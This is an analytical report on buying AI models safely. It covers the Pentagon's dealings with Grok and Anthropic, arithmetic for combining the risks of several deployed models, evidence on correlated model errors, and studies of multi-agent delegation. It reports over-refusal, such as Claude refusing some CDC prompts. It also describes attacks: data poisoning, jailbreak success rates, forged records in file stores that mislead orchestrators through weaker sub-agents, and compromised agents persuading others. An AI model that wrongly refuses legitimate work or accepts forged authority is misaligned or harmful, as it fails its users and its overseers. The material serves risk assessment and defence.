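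FedScoop got this account from a GSA official, and it includes no scores or pass mark. If the July answers did come from the system prompt, Grok 4 could pass a test without that prompt and still give equally bad answers with a similar one.

GSA also runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models from different developers. In September 2025 it offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not Grok. A GSA spokesperson had said the month before that nobody should take a model's absence as a final decision.

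### The warnings about Grok

*Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (The Wall Street Journal, 27 February 2026) reported that safety concerns were the main reason Grok was absent from USAi. GSA officials had recently been told to put xAI's logo on the site, but the model was still missing. The newspaper relied heavily on unnamed sources, who described several separate assessments. The table adds GSA's 2025 tests.

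| Who | When | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 2024 | Grok had security problems that other models, including Claude, didn't |
| The Pentagon's AI office | Under President Biden | It should not use Grok, because of weak guardrails, too little red teaming and training data that was hard to trace |
| GSA's safety team and chief data officer | Summer 2025 | Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines |
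| The Pentagon's responsible-AI team | Before February 2026 | Grok had safety problems and might not meet government ethics standards |
| A GSA team studying AI | By February 2026 | Grok tended towards "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" |

GSA's two conclusions may both be right, despite appearing to conflict, because the later one was about Grok without safeguards. The NSA's review is weaker evidence about what GSA was selling, because xAI didn't release Grok 4 until eight months later.

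People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told The Wall Street Journal that it was more vulnerable than other models to *data poisoning*, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. This weakness would worry a military buyer more than offensive jokes, because an enemy could exploit it.

Despite this, the Pentagon continued to work with xAI. It had given xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, alongside similar ones for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 February 2026, the news site Axios reported a deal to use Grok in classified systems. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demand that the company's models be available in all lawful scenarios.

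Asked about the warnings, Josh Gruenbaum of GSA said the agency had followed its established procedures and stood by its decision to keep Grok available. A Pentagon spokesman said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and would soon add Grok to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. Neither reply addressed the finding about unsafe compliance. Musk and xAI didn't respond to the newspaper. Officials did see Grok's readiness to comply as an advantage in war games, where it made Grok good at playing the enemy.

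Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 15 March with ten questions and requests. She asked whether the Pentagon had required xAI to address concerns raised by GSA, the NSA and the Pentagon's own responsible-AI chief, and whether it had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation. The chief, Matthew Johnson, had left in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Only three of the Pentagon's ten authorized responsible-AI jobs were filled that month, according to a GAO finding linked in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

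### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Claude had a much smoother start. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout, the Pentagon's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Before March 2026, the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic.

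In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated.

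On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with the company.

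GSA suspended all of Anthropic's models on USAi the same day, which was also the day the newspaper published its report on Grok. GSA had kept Grok off the platform largely for safety reasons, but its reasons for suspending Anthropic's models were unrelated to any test.

### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. According to Lawfare, no American company is known to have received either designation before. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of these powers, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm in 2025. Anthropic sued over each designation in a separate court on 9 March.

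| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
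| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the first law concerns covert acts, such as planting malicious code, not open disagreement about contract terms. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the government didn't rebut evidence that Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

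The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin observed that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it, and that the government hadn't explained in its record why those tests would miss the tampering. She also found no sign that officials had considered milder measures. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. She ruled that it had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, but stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

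The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, sets out the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product with good intentions, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military can't keep using an old one forever, even if Anthropic has no switch to turn Claude off.

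The majority gave weight to an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised concern that the software might stop working. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break with Anthropic instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, it found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

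Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deliberate deception. In her view, the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both readings can stand, but the courts disagreed about the motive. Lin's view of the motive seems stronger on the documents she describes, since Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The majority's strongest point is that the Pentagon was demanding the same term from every AI supplier, whatever the supplier had written in public.

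On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. As of mid-November the case was still open. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three are too few to support a firm forecast. Meanwhile, the second designation remains in force, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products.

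### Two meanings of "risk"

The officials who warned about Grok worried that the model does too much of what people ask, while the Pentagon's leaders worried that a supplier's limits could stop the buyer from doing something lawful. Both risks are real, and a buyer that reduces one may increase the other.

The case for the Pentagon starts with accountability, because voters can remove the politicians who direct the military but not a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, wrote that a supplier can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Katsas described how an overly constrained model could shut down and make an important operation fail. Another argument is practical: a buyer can put filters and permissions around a model that complies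 too readily, but can't remove refusals that a developer has trained into a closed model.

This kind of refusal has happened. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. But soldiers in the middle of an operation might not have time to wait for a supplier to fix such a problem.

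The first argument for Anthropic is that a developer has seen its model fail in ways the buyer hasn't, so a restriction on use can warn of those failures, much as an aircraft maker's load limit does. A model may be unreliable at a task even when the use is lawful. A stated limit is also easier to plan for than excessive compliance, because the buyer knows about it before signing and can choose another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. With an overly compliant model, the buyer gets no such notice, and the model may obey a careless employee or an intruder as readily as a commander.

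The two restrictions in dispute existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. The terms therefore gave Anthropic no way to switch Claude off during an operation. A refusal trained into the model could have blocked a task, but the Pentagon could test for such refusals before approving a version.

A buyer can measure and compare both risks. Suppose a model should refuse 100 of every 10,000 requests it receives. Hypothetical model P complies with 50 of those 100 and wrongly refuses 10 of the 9,900 legitimate requests. Model Q complies with only 5 but wrongly refuses 99.

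| Relative cost of each error | P's total cost | Q's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance costs 10, wrongful refusal costs 1 | 510 | 149 |
| Harmful compliance costs 1, wrongful refusal costs 10 | 150 | 995 |

An office that handles personnel files would probably choose Q, and a unit that needs an answer within seconds might reasonably choose P. The government's reasons for excluding Anthropic, as Lin describes them, didn't include a refusal rate for the version of Claude the Pentagon was using. The officials who approved Grok for classified use didn't publish a compliance rate either, so the public argument was about whom to trust.

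### How far the cases apply to other buyers

Safety findings about Grok from several agencies reached senior officials, but the Pentagon went ahead with it anyway. This shows that a buyer won't always act on a warning, even after the right people have read it. The findings still had some influence. The NSA's review discouraged parts of the Pentagon from using Grok, and GSA kept it off USAi for months while leaving it on sale. As in the surveys of companies, the information seems to have affected where people used a model more than whether the organization bought it.

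The cases can't show how often this happens, and they aren't independent of each other. News of xAI's classified deal came the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, and he told the company that he had many other vendors. Politics could also explain both outcomes without any role for safety evidence. Musk had advised Trump, while Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Few buyers choose software under such conditions. In addition, people who leak to reporters are more likely to have lost the argument than won it.

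Some private buyers reacted to the dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. These customers had learned that they might lose government work by using Claude, but nothing new about how it behaves. The risk of losing work is a sensible thing for a contractor to consider, but it is a poor measure of a model's safety.

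A private company can overrule its own reviewers just as the Pentagon did, though it can't label a supplier a threat to national security. It can make quiet overrides harder by requiring the executive who approves a model against the reviewers' advice to record the reason beside the model's entry in the register.

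## Calculating the risk of several models together

An executive who approves a model against the reviewers' advice should know how much risk it adds to the rest of the fleet. The weakest-link claim is a shortcut that treats the least safe model's risk as the risk of the whole fleet. It can easily point to the wrong model when deployments don't interact, but it works much better when one model's mistakes can set off another's.

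### Expected loss and the chance of a failure

To find the *expected loss*, the buyer multiplies each deployment's number of tasks (n) by its failure rate (p) and the average harm of one failure (h), then adds up the results:

> expected loss = n₁p₁h₁ + n₂p₂h₂ + n₃p₃h₃ + …

Fleet risk also includes the chance of at least one failure. The fleet avoids failure only if every deployment does, so with independent failures

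> chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × …

The table gives invented monthly figures for the example organization, which uses A for letters, B for code, C for tagging mail and D for personnel summaries.

| | Tasks | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected failures | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | 1 | $1,000 |
| B | 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | $200,000 | 0.1 | $20,000 |
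| C | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $2 | 500 | $1,000 |
| D | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | 0.2 | $2,000 |
| Total | 607,000 | | | 501.3 | **$24,000** |

C is the least safe model per task and causes 99.7% of the failures, but only 4% of the loss. B causes 83% of the loss, although it fails fifty times less often per task than C. Replacing C with a model that never failed would save the organization $1,000 a month, while halving B's failure rate would save $10,000 a month.

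The chance of at least one failure is practically 100%, because C alone makes about 500 mistakes a month. That figure doesn't help the buyer make decisions, so the buyer should count only severe failures. If "severe" means a cost of $10,000 or more, only B and D matter. In a given month, B has a 9.5% chance of at least one severe failure and D has an 18% chance, so the chance for the whole fleet is 26%.

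The buyer needs both measures because the expected loss doesn't show how uneven the losses are. B costs an average of $20,000 a month, but it costs nothing in about nine months out of ten and at least $200,000 in the others. A large bank could treat the average as a running cost, but a small firm might not survive a bad month.

Multiplying a deployment's monthly tasks by the harm per failure shows how much its failure rate matters. If the rate rises by one in a million, the monthly loss rises by $1,000 for B, $100 for A, $20 for D and $1 for C. These amounts depend on the job, not the model, so the buyer can calculate them before testing any models. They are a reason to put the safest model in B, even if C then gets a worse one.

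B's failure rate is both the least certain number in the table and the most important, so the total of $24,000 is only as reliable as that estimate. Even 3,000 tests of B without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, B's expected loss would be $1 million a month instead of $20,000.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who provides them. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for combining people's contributions. The amount provided can be the sum of the contributions, the smallest one (the weakest-link rule) or the largest one (the best-shot rule). The weakest-link rule tends to apply when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, and the best-shot rule when one person's success is enough for everybody.

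Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same rules to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. If a wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work, the sum of their efforts matters. If attackers can choose where to climb, the wall's lowest point matters. If the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest wall matters. Varian adds that many real systems mix these cases.

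A fleet of AI models is one of these mixtures. The ordinary mistakes of separate deployments add up, as in the table. The weakest-link rule applies when an attacker wants something that several deployments can reach, such as a customer database, and can try each of them. The best-shot rule applies when any one of a set of checkers can stop a bad action.

When a task passes through several models and any mistake spoils the result, the outcome is slightly worse than the weakest-link rule predicts. Four steps that each succeed 99% of the time produce a good result only 96% of the time. If three steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 95% of the time, the result is good 94.7% of the time, so almost all the risk comes from the worst step. The weakest-link rule is a good approximation whenever one term in the sum is much larger than the rest. In the example, that term is B's, although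 B has neither the highest failure rate nor the most tasks.

Varian also found that adding people makes a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard to take care and so takes little. If care is equally hard and equally beneficial for everyone, adding people makes no difference under the weakest-link rule. In a fleet of AI models, the teams that run the models choose how much care to take. A fleet managed by twelve departments is therefore likely to include one that neglects its updates, even if all twelve bought the same model.

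Free riding is a risk under the other two rules. When only the sum or the best contribution counts, Varian's model predicts that one person does all the work. B's team might likewise test the agent less carefully after hearing that another model reviews its output.

### A link between C and B

The table assumes that C's mistakes don't affect the other models. Suppose instead that B starts work whenever C tags a message as a fault report, and that 1% of C's errors lead B to take a wrong action on a live system. C makes 500 errors a month, so B takes an average of five wrong actions, each costing $200,000. The expected loss rises by $1,000,000 to $1,024,000, about 43 times the earlier total. The monthly chance of at least one severe failure rises from 26% to more than 99%.

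The average harm from one of C's errors has risen from $2 to $2,002 because C can now affect a system it has no permission to touch. Neither model has become worse at its job. C's errors now account for 98% of the loss, so the weakest-link claim now holds.

The 1% is invented, but a much smaller rate would still matter. If one in 5,000 of C's errors triggered a wrong action, C would cause as much damage through B as B causes by itself. Such a rate would be hard to rule out by testing. A buyer who showed B 300 of C's typical errors and saw no wrong action could be confident only that the rate was below about 1%, the rate that adds $1,000,000.

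### Common-mode failure

Deployments that share a model can fail together without passing anything to each other. Sharing a model doesn't change the expected loss as long as each deployment's failure rate stays the same, but it changes how the losses are spread over time. Suppose ten deployments each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month:

| | Ten models with independent faults | One shared model |
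|---|---|---|
| Expected number of faulty deployments | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one fault | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail together | Practically zero | 1% |

Using different models across deployments makes faults more frequent, but each fault affects fewer deployments. This is better when staff can repair one or two deployments at a time but not ten. If a single fault would already be a disaster, ten equally safe models are worse than one, because any of the ten could cause it.

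Nagaraj and Lee prove that a larger fleet doesn't dilute the risk from a shared model. In their theorem, each agent's harm comes partly from its own errors, which are independent of the other agents', and partly from a common shock, such as a bad update, that hits every agent at once. They measure the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases, known as the *expected shortfall*.

In one illustration, each agent's own errors cause an average loss of 0.15 units, and there is a 3% chance of a shock that adds a loss of one unit for every agent. The expected loss per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18. As the fleet grows, the agents' own errors average out, and the loss per agent from them approaches 0.15 in good and bad cases alike. The shock doesn't average out, because it affects every agent at once. The expected shortfall here is the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of cases. Those cases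 include all of the 3% with a shock, so the shock adds 3/5, or 0.6, to the average. The expected shortfall therefore approaches 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75, more than four times the expected loss, and adding agents can't bring it below that. Without the shock, it would fall towards 0.15.

By the same calculation, splitting a very large fleet evenly between two developers' models with independent shocks would reduce the expected shortfall from 0.75 to 0.66. With four developers, it would be 0.43. The chance of at least one shock would rise from 3% to 6% with two developers and 11% with four. These reductions in shortfall are the best case, because shocks to different models aren't fully independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities.

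Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for irreversible harm. In their example, a shared fault raises each agent's chance of an irreversible action from 1% to 50%, and the expected shortfall is 0.304 per agent. Detecting the action afterwards doesn't reduce this figure. If only half the agents were exposed to the fault, the figure would fall to 0.157. The theorem assumes review always comes too late, so it isn't evidence against human approval before the action.

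### How links between agents set a threshold

In another theorem, Nagaraj and Lee treat a compromised agent like a person with an infectious disease. The *branching ratio* is the average number of links from an agent to others, multiplied by the chance that a compromise passes along each link. If each agent has four links and a compromise passes along 20% of them, the ratio is 0.8. Each compromised agent then infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. Above a ratio of 1, it can reach a large share of the fleet. That share, S, solves

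> S = 1 − e^(−βS)

where β is the branching ratio. At a ratio of 1.2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches 31% of the fleet, and at 2 it reaches 80%. A small increase in the number of links can therefore turn a local problem into a general one.

Dividing the fleet into groups with no links between them limits an outbreak to one group. With a ratio of 2 and four equal groups, a single outbreak reaches 20% of the fleet instead of 80%. The limit fails if an attacker compromises an agent in each group. Using different models can lower the ratio too, because an attack written for one model may not work on another.

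A compromised agent can also persuade other agents by making a request look authorized. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, technical links such as shared passwords give a ratio of 0.8, and persuasion adds 0.4. A security team that checked only the technical links would think the fleet was below the threshold when the true ratio was 1.2. Nobody knows how well a persuasive message written for one model works on others, so using different models may help less against persuasion.

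Even agents that share no model can fail together if they copy one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee show that this alone is enough to create a loss that doesn't shrink as the fleet grows. Whether AI agents behave this way is unknown. In an earlier experiment Nagaraj and Lee cite, AI agents followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for human finance professionals, but the experiment didn't test the agents under stress.

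The numbers are illustrative, and the threshold applies to very large networks with random links. Nagaraj and Lee checked it with simulations of 4,000 agents. An organization with ten agents that all report to one orchestrator has a very different network. It can still learn from the theorem that links multiply risk, but it should not rely on a ratio of 0.9 to keep it safe.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

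Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, Helm, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

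Having the same developer raised models' agreement on errors by only about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. Some of this agreement arises because some wrong options are easy to mistake for the right answer. Whatever the cause, models that make the same mistakes are less useful to a buyer who wants one to catch the other's.

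Newer tests have found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine model judges provides. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is r, the panel is worth about

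> k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested how often every model in a pool fails on the same question. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems. In smaller pools, the joint failure rate was 7.9% on hard programming problems and 12.7% on free-text science questions. When Chen gave the science questions as multiple choice, there were no joint failures. The percentages are rough because they represent only 17, 5 and 10 joint failures, and an error in the answer key would look like a joint failure. The difference between formats still matters because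 most office work is closer to free text than to multiple choice.

Chen explains the pattern by assuming that all the models fail on the same small share of questions and fail independently on the rest. Suppose that all of them fail on 1% of questions, and each fails on 5% of the others. One model then fails on 5.95% of all questions. Two models both fail on 1.25% and three all fail on 1.01%, and adding more cannot bring the rate below 1%. In this example, the second model provides almost all of the benefit.

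Weak models can also make a group less accurate than its strongest member. When Chen combined models in groups of three on hard questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group. But among models of similar quality, three different models beat three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points.

### Redundancy in programming

The evidence on code is more encouraging and directly relevant to B. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which human programmers independently wrote versions of the same missile-launch program. Coding agents wrote 48 versions that passed a short acceptance test. At least two versions failed on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

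Voting still reduced failures by about two-thirds. On average, a single version failed on 387 of the million inputs, while a group of three that used the majority answer failed on 131. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting corrected errors made by one version but not those that several versions shared. For example, many versions used the wrong formula for the smallest circle around three points.

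Other shared faults came from an ambiguity in the specification. A buyer who gives several models the same unclear instructions creates a common-mode failure that choosing different developers cannot prevent.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

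### Choosing a checker

When one model checks another, the dangerous case is a false statement that both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept

> p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

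of the false claims. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept 0.5%. If the better model's errors were all among the other's, both would accept 5%, so the same two error rates allow a tenfold difference.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity as well as its text. With one method of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

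The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than variety. If a model has a 10% error rate and its checker has a 5% error rate, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the joint error rate from 2.9% to 2.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a checker with a 2% error rate cuts it to 1.7%. A better checker from the same developer can therefore be safer than a weaker one from a rival. Reviewers differ a lot in strength. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers from other models found between 35% and 58% of factual errors.

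Some pairs of models are much more independent than others, and which pairs are independent depends on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.74. A buyer therefore has to measure the independence of two models on its own tasks, because it can't look this up by brand.

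If the buyer has a set of tasks with known answers, it can run both models on them and count the mistakes they share. Without known answers, it can use a method from Gorbett and colleagues, which gives both models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. Counting these pairs gives a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses pairs where both models accept only the false claim.

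For a larger pool, Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the wording of 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much structure two models' answers share by checking how much better the answers compress together than separately. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen for variety on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, and Tieman and Markou didn't test agents. But the method needs no answer key, and they consider it more informative than counting developers or model families.

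### When another developer's model lowers the risk

The effect of adding a second model depends on whether either model can do harm alone or both have to fail. Suppose an organization uses GPT-6 Astra to control access to its customer database and considers adding GPT-5.6 Sol. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers broke through within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. If either model can release data, attackers have a 33% chance of beating at least one, almost four times the chance with Astra alone, assuming the models fail independently. If both must approve each release, the chance of beating both is 2.3% under the same assumption, nearly three-quarters lower than with Astra alone. In the worst case, where every attack that beats Astra also beats Sol, the chance stays at 8.5%.

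Requiring two models to approve each request can block more legitimate requests than requiring one. If each model wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests and the refusals don't overlap, 2% of those requests fail. That rate may be acceptable for deleting live data but too high for tagging mail.

A second developer also protects the buyer against losing a supplier. GSA's same-day suspension of Anthropic's models left no time to test a replacement. A backup can be much less reliable than the main model without adding much to the expected loss, provided the buyer seldom uses it. If 1% of B's tasks went to a backup that failed ten times as often, the expected loss would rise by only $1,800 a month. If the backup did all of B's work for a month, the expected loss would be $200,000, and it might be better to pause B. A backup also doesn't help if it runs on the same cloud host as the main model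 and that host fails.

Another developer's model adds a weak point if it gets its own access to something valuable, if outsiders can write to it, or if other agents act on its output without checking it. It also adds risk when its vote counts as much as a better model's. If C only tags mail and nothing acts on the tags, a cheap model from another developer is a reasonable choice. Once B acts on the tags, the buyer has to judge C by the damage B can do.

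## What happens when models pass work to each other

The calculation in which C's mistakes set off B used an invented rate. Researchers have measured how often a strong model accepts a false report from a weaker one, and in some tests the rate was above 40%. Their results are the best evidence so far for the weakest-link claim. But other experiments and two proofs indicate that a group of models can be safer than its least safe member, or less safe than any of its members.

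### A strong model that relies on a weaker reader

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, had coding agents answer 180 questions from a store of files. The questions were about invented facts, such as who designed a treaty, so that no model could know the answers from its training. Each question had two possible answers, and the store contained a genuine record with the right one and at least one forged record supporting the wrong one. They made most of the forgeries so that a careful reader could spot them. They counted a failure only if a model gave the right answer without the forgery and the forger's answer with it.

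Two of the three systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, were ordinary products that can start sub-agents. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was the orchestrator and Claude Haiku 4.5 the weaker sub-agent. In Codex, the pair was GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The third system was a simple harness that the researchers wrote, with five pairs of strong and weak models. In some trials the orchestrator searched the files itself, while in others it had to send a sub-agent to search them and rely on the sub-agent's report.

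The table gives the number of failures in the four tests behind the study's main claim.

| System and type of forgery | Strong model reads the files | Weaker model reads them alone | Strong model relies on a weaker sub-agent | Strong model relies on an equally strong sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false authority | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, several methods combined | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
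| Codex, false authority | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
| Researchers' harness, repetition | 0/540 | Not reported | 553/900 | 11/540 |

Strong models that read the files themselves failed twice in 1,080 trials. When they relied on weaker sub-agents, they failed in 11% to 61% of trials. Sub-agents as strong as the main model caused almost no failures, so delegation alone doesn't explain the difference. When the file store contained no forgeries, neither product failed on any of the 180 facts when it delegated.

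The 61% from the researchers' harness is a poor guide for companies buying current models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, both years old, were the sub-agents in three of the five pairs and accounted for 313 of the 553 failures. The results for Claude Code and Codex are more relevant, although both developers have since released stronger models.

Different instructions may also explain part of the effect. A model that read the files itself had to choose between two named answers, while a sub-agent usually had to summarise what the files contained. Wang and Mannby could match the instructions only in their own harness, so they can't rule out this explanation for the two products.

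The researchers repeated the test on a small scale with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. Strong models never failed in 59 trials when they read these files themselves, but failed in 32 of 60 when they delegated the reading. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with one quick search. This is mildly reassuring if B delegates reading code, but not if it delegates reading manuals, fault reports or company policies.

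### What the report leaves out

Claude Code passes on its sub-agents' messages, so the researchers could compare the reports with the files. In the test that combined several methods of forgery, Opus 5 flagged the forged record's lack of proper provenance in all 180 trials where it read the files itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 trials. The missing warning seems to matter a great deal, since Opus gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 trials (64%) where the report left it out. Even when the report included the warning, Opus gave the wrong answer in 21 of 96 trials (22%).

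The pattern was much weaker for forgeries that claimed false authority. Opus failed in 13% of trials when the report omitted the warning and in 7% when the warning was included, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Opus also did less work itself when it delegated, averaging 3.2 steps with tools when it sent Haiku to read the files and 6.3 when it read them itself. Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation removes the occasion to check a claim but not the ability. They call this a hypothesis because delegation changes both the number of steps and what the orchestrator sees. To test it, they would have to keep the delegation and vary only whether the orchestrator looks at the original record.

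Models were more likely to accept a forged report when it came as the result of a sub-agent's work (85% of trials) than when the same text came as a message from another agent (46%).

Handoffs can also make an unverified claim look like a fact. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examined claims that someone had authorised an action. As agents summarised these claims and passed them on, they often left out that nobody had verified them. Models that monitored the work then approved risky actions much more often. For example, an email might claim that a manager has approved a payment, but the next agent might read only that the manager has approved it.

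Models also lose information when they delegate to equally strong models, even without an attacker. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) had four models look up facts such as the publication years of books and the growth rates of economies. Each model either searched the web itself or delegated every search to a copy of itself. For facts from before the models' training ended, they were right 77% of the time with either method. For newer facts, they were right 75% of the time when they searched directly and 66% when they delegated. The worst case was GPT-5 on recent economic growth, where delegation lowered accuracy from 89% to 35%.

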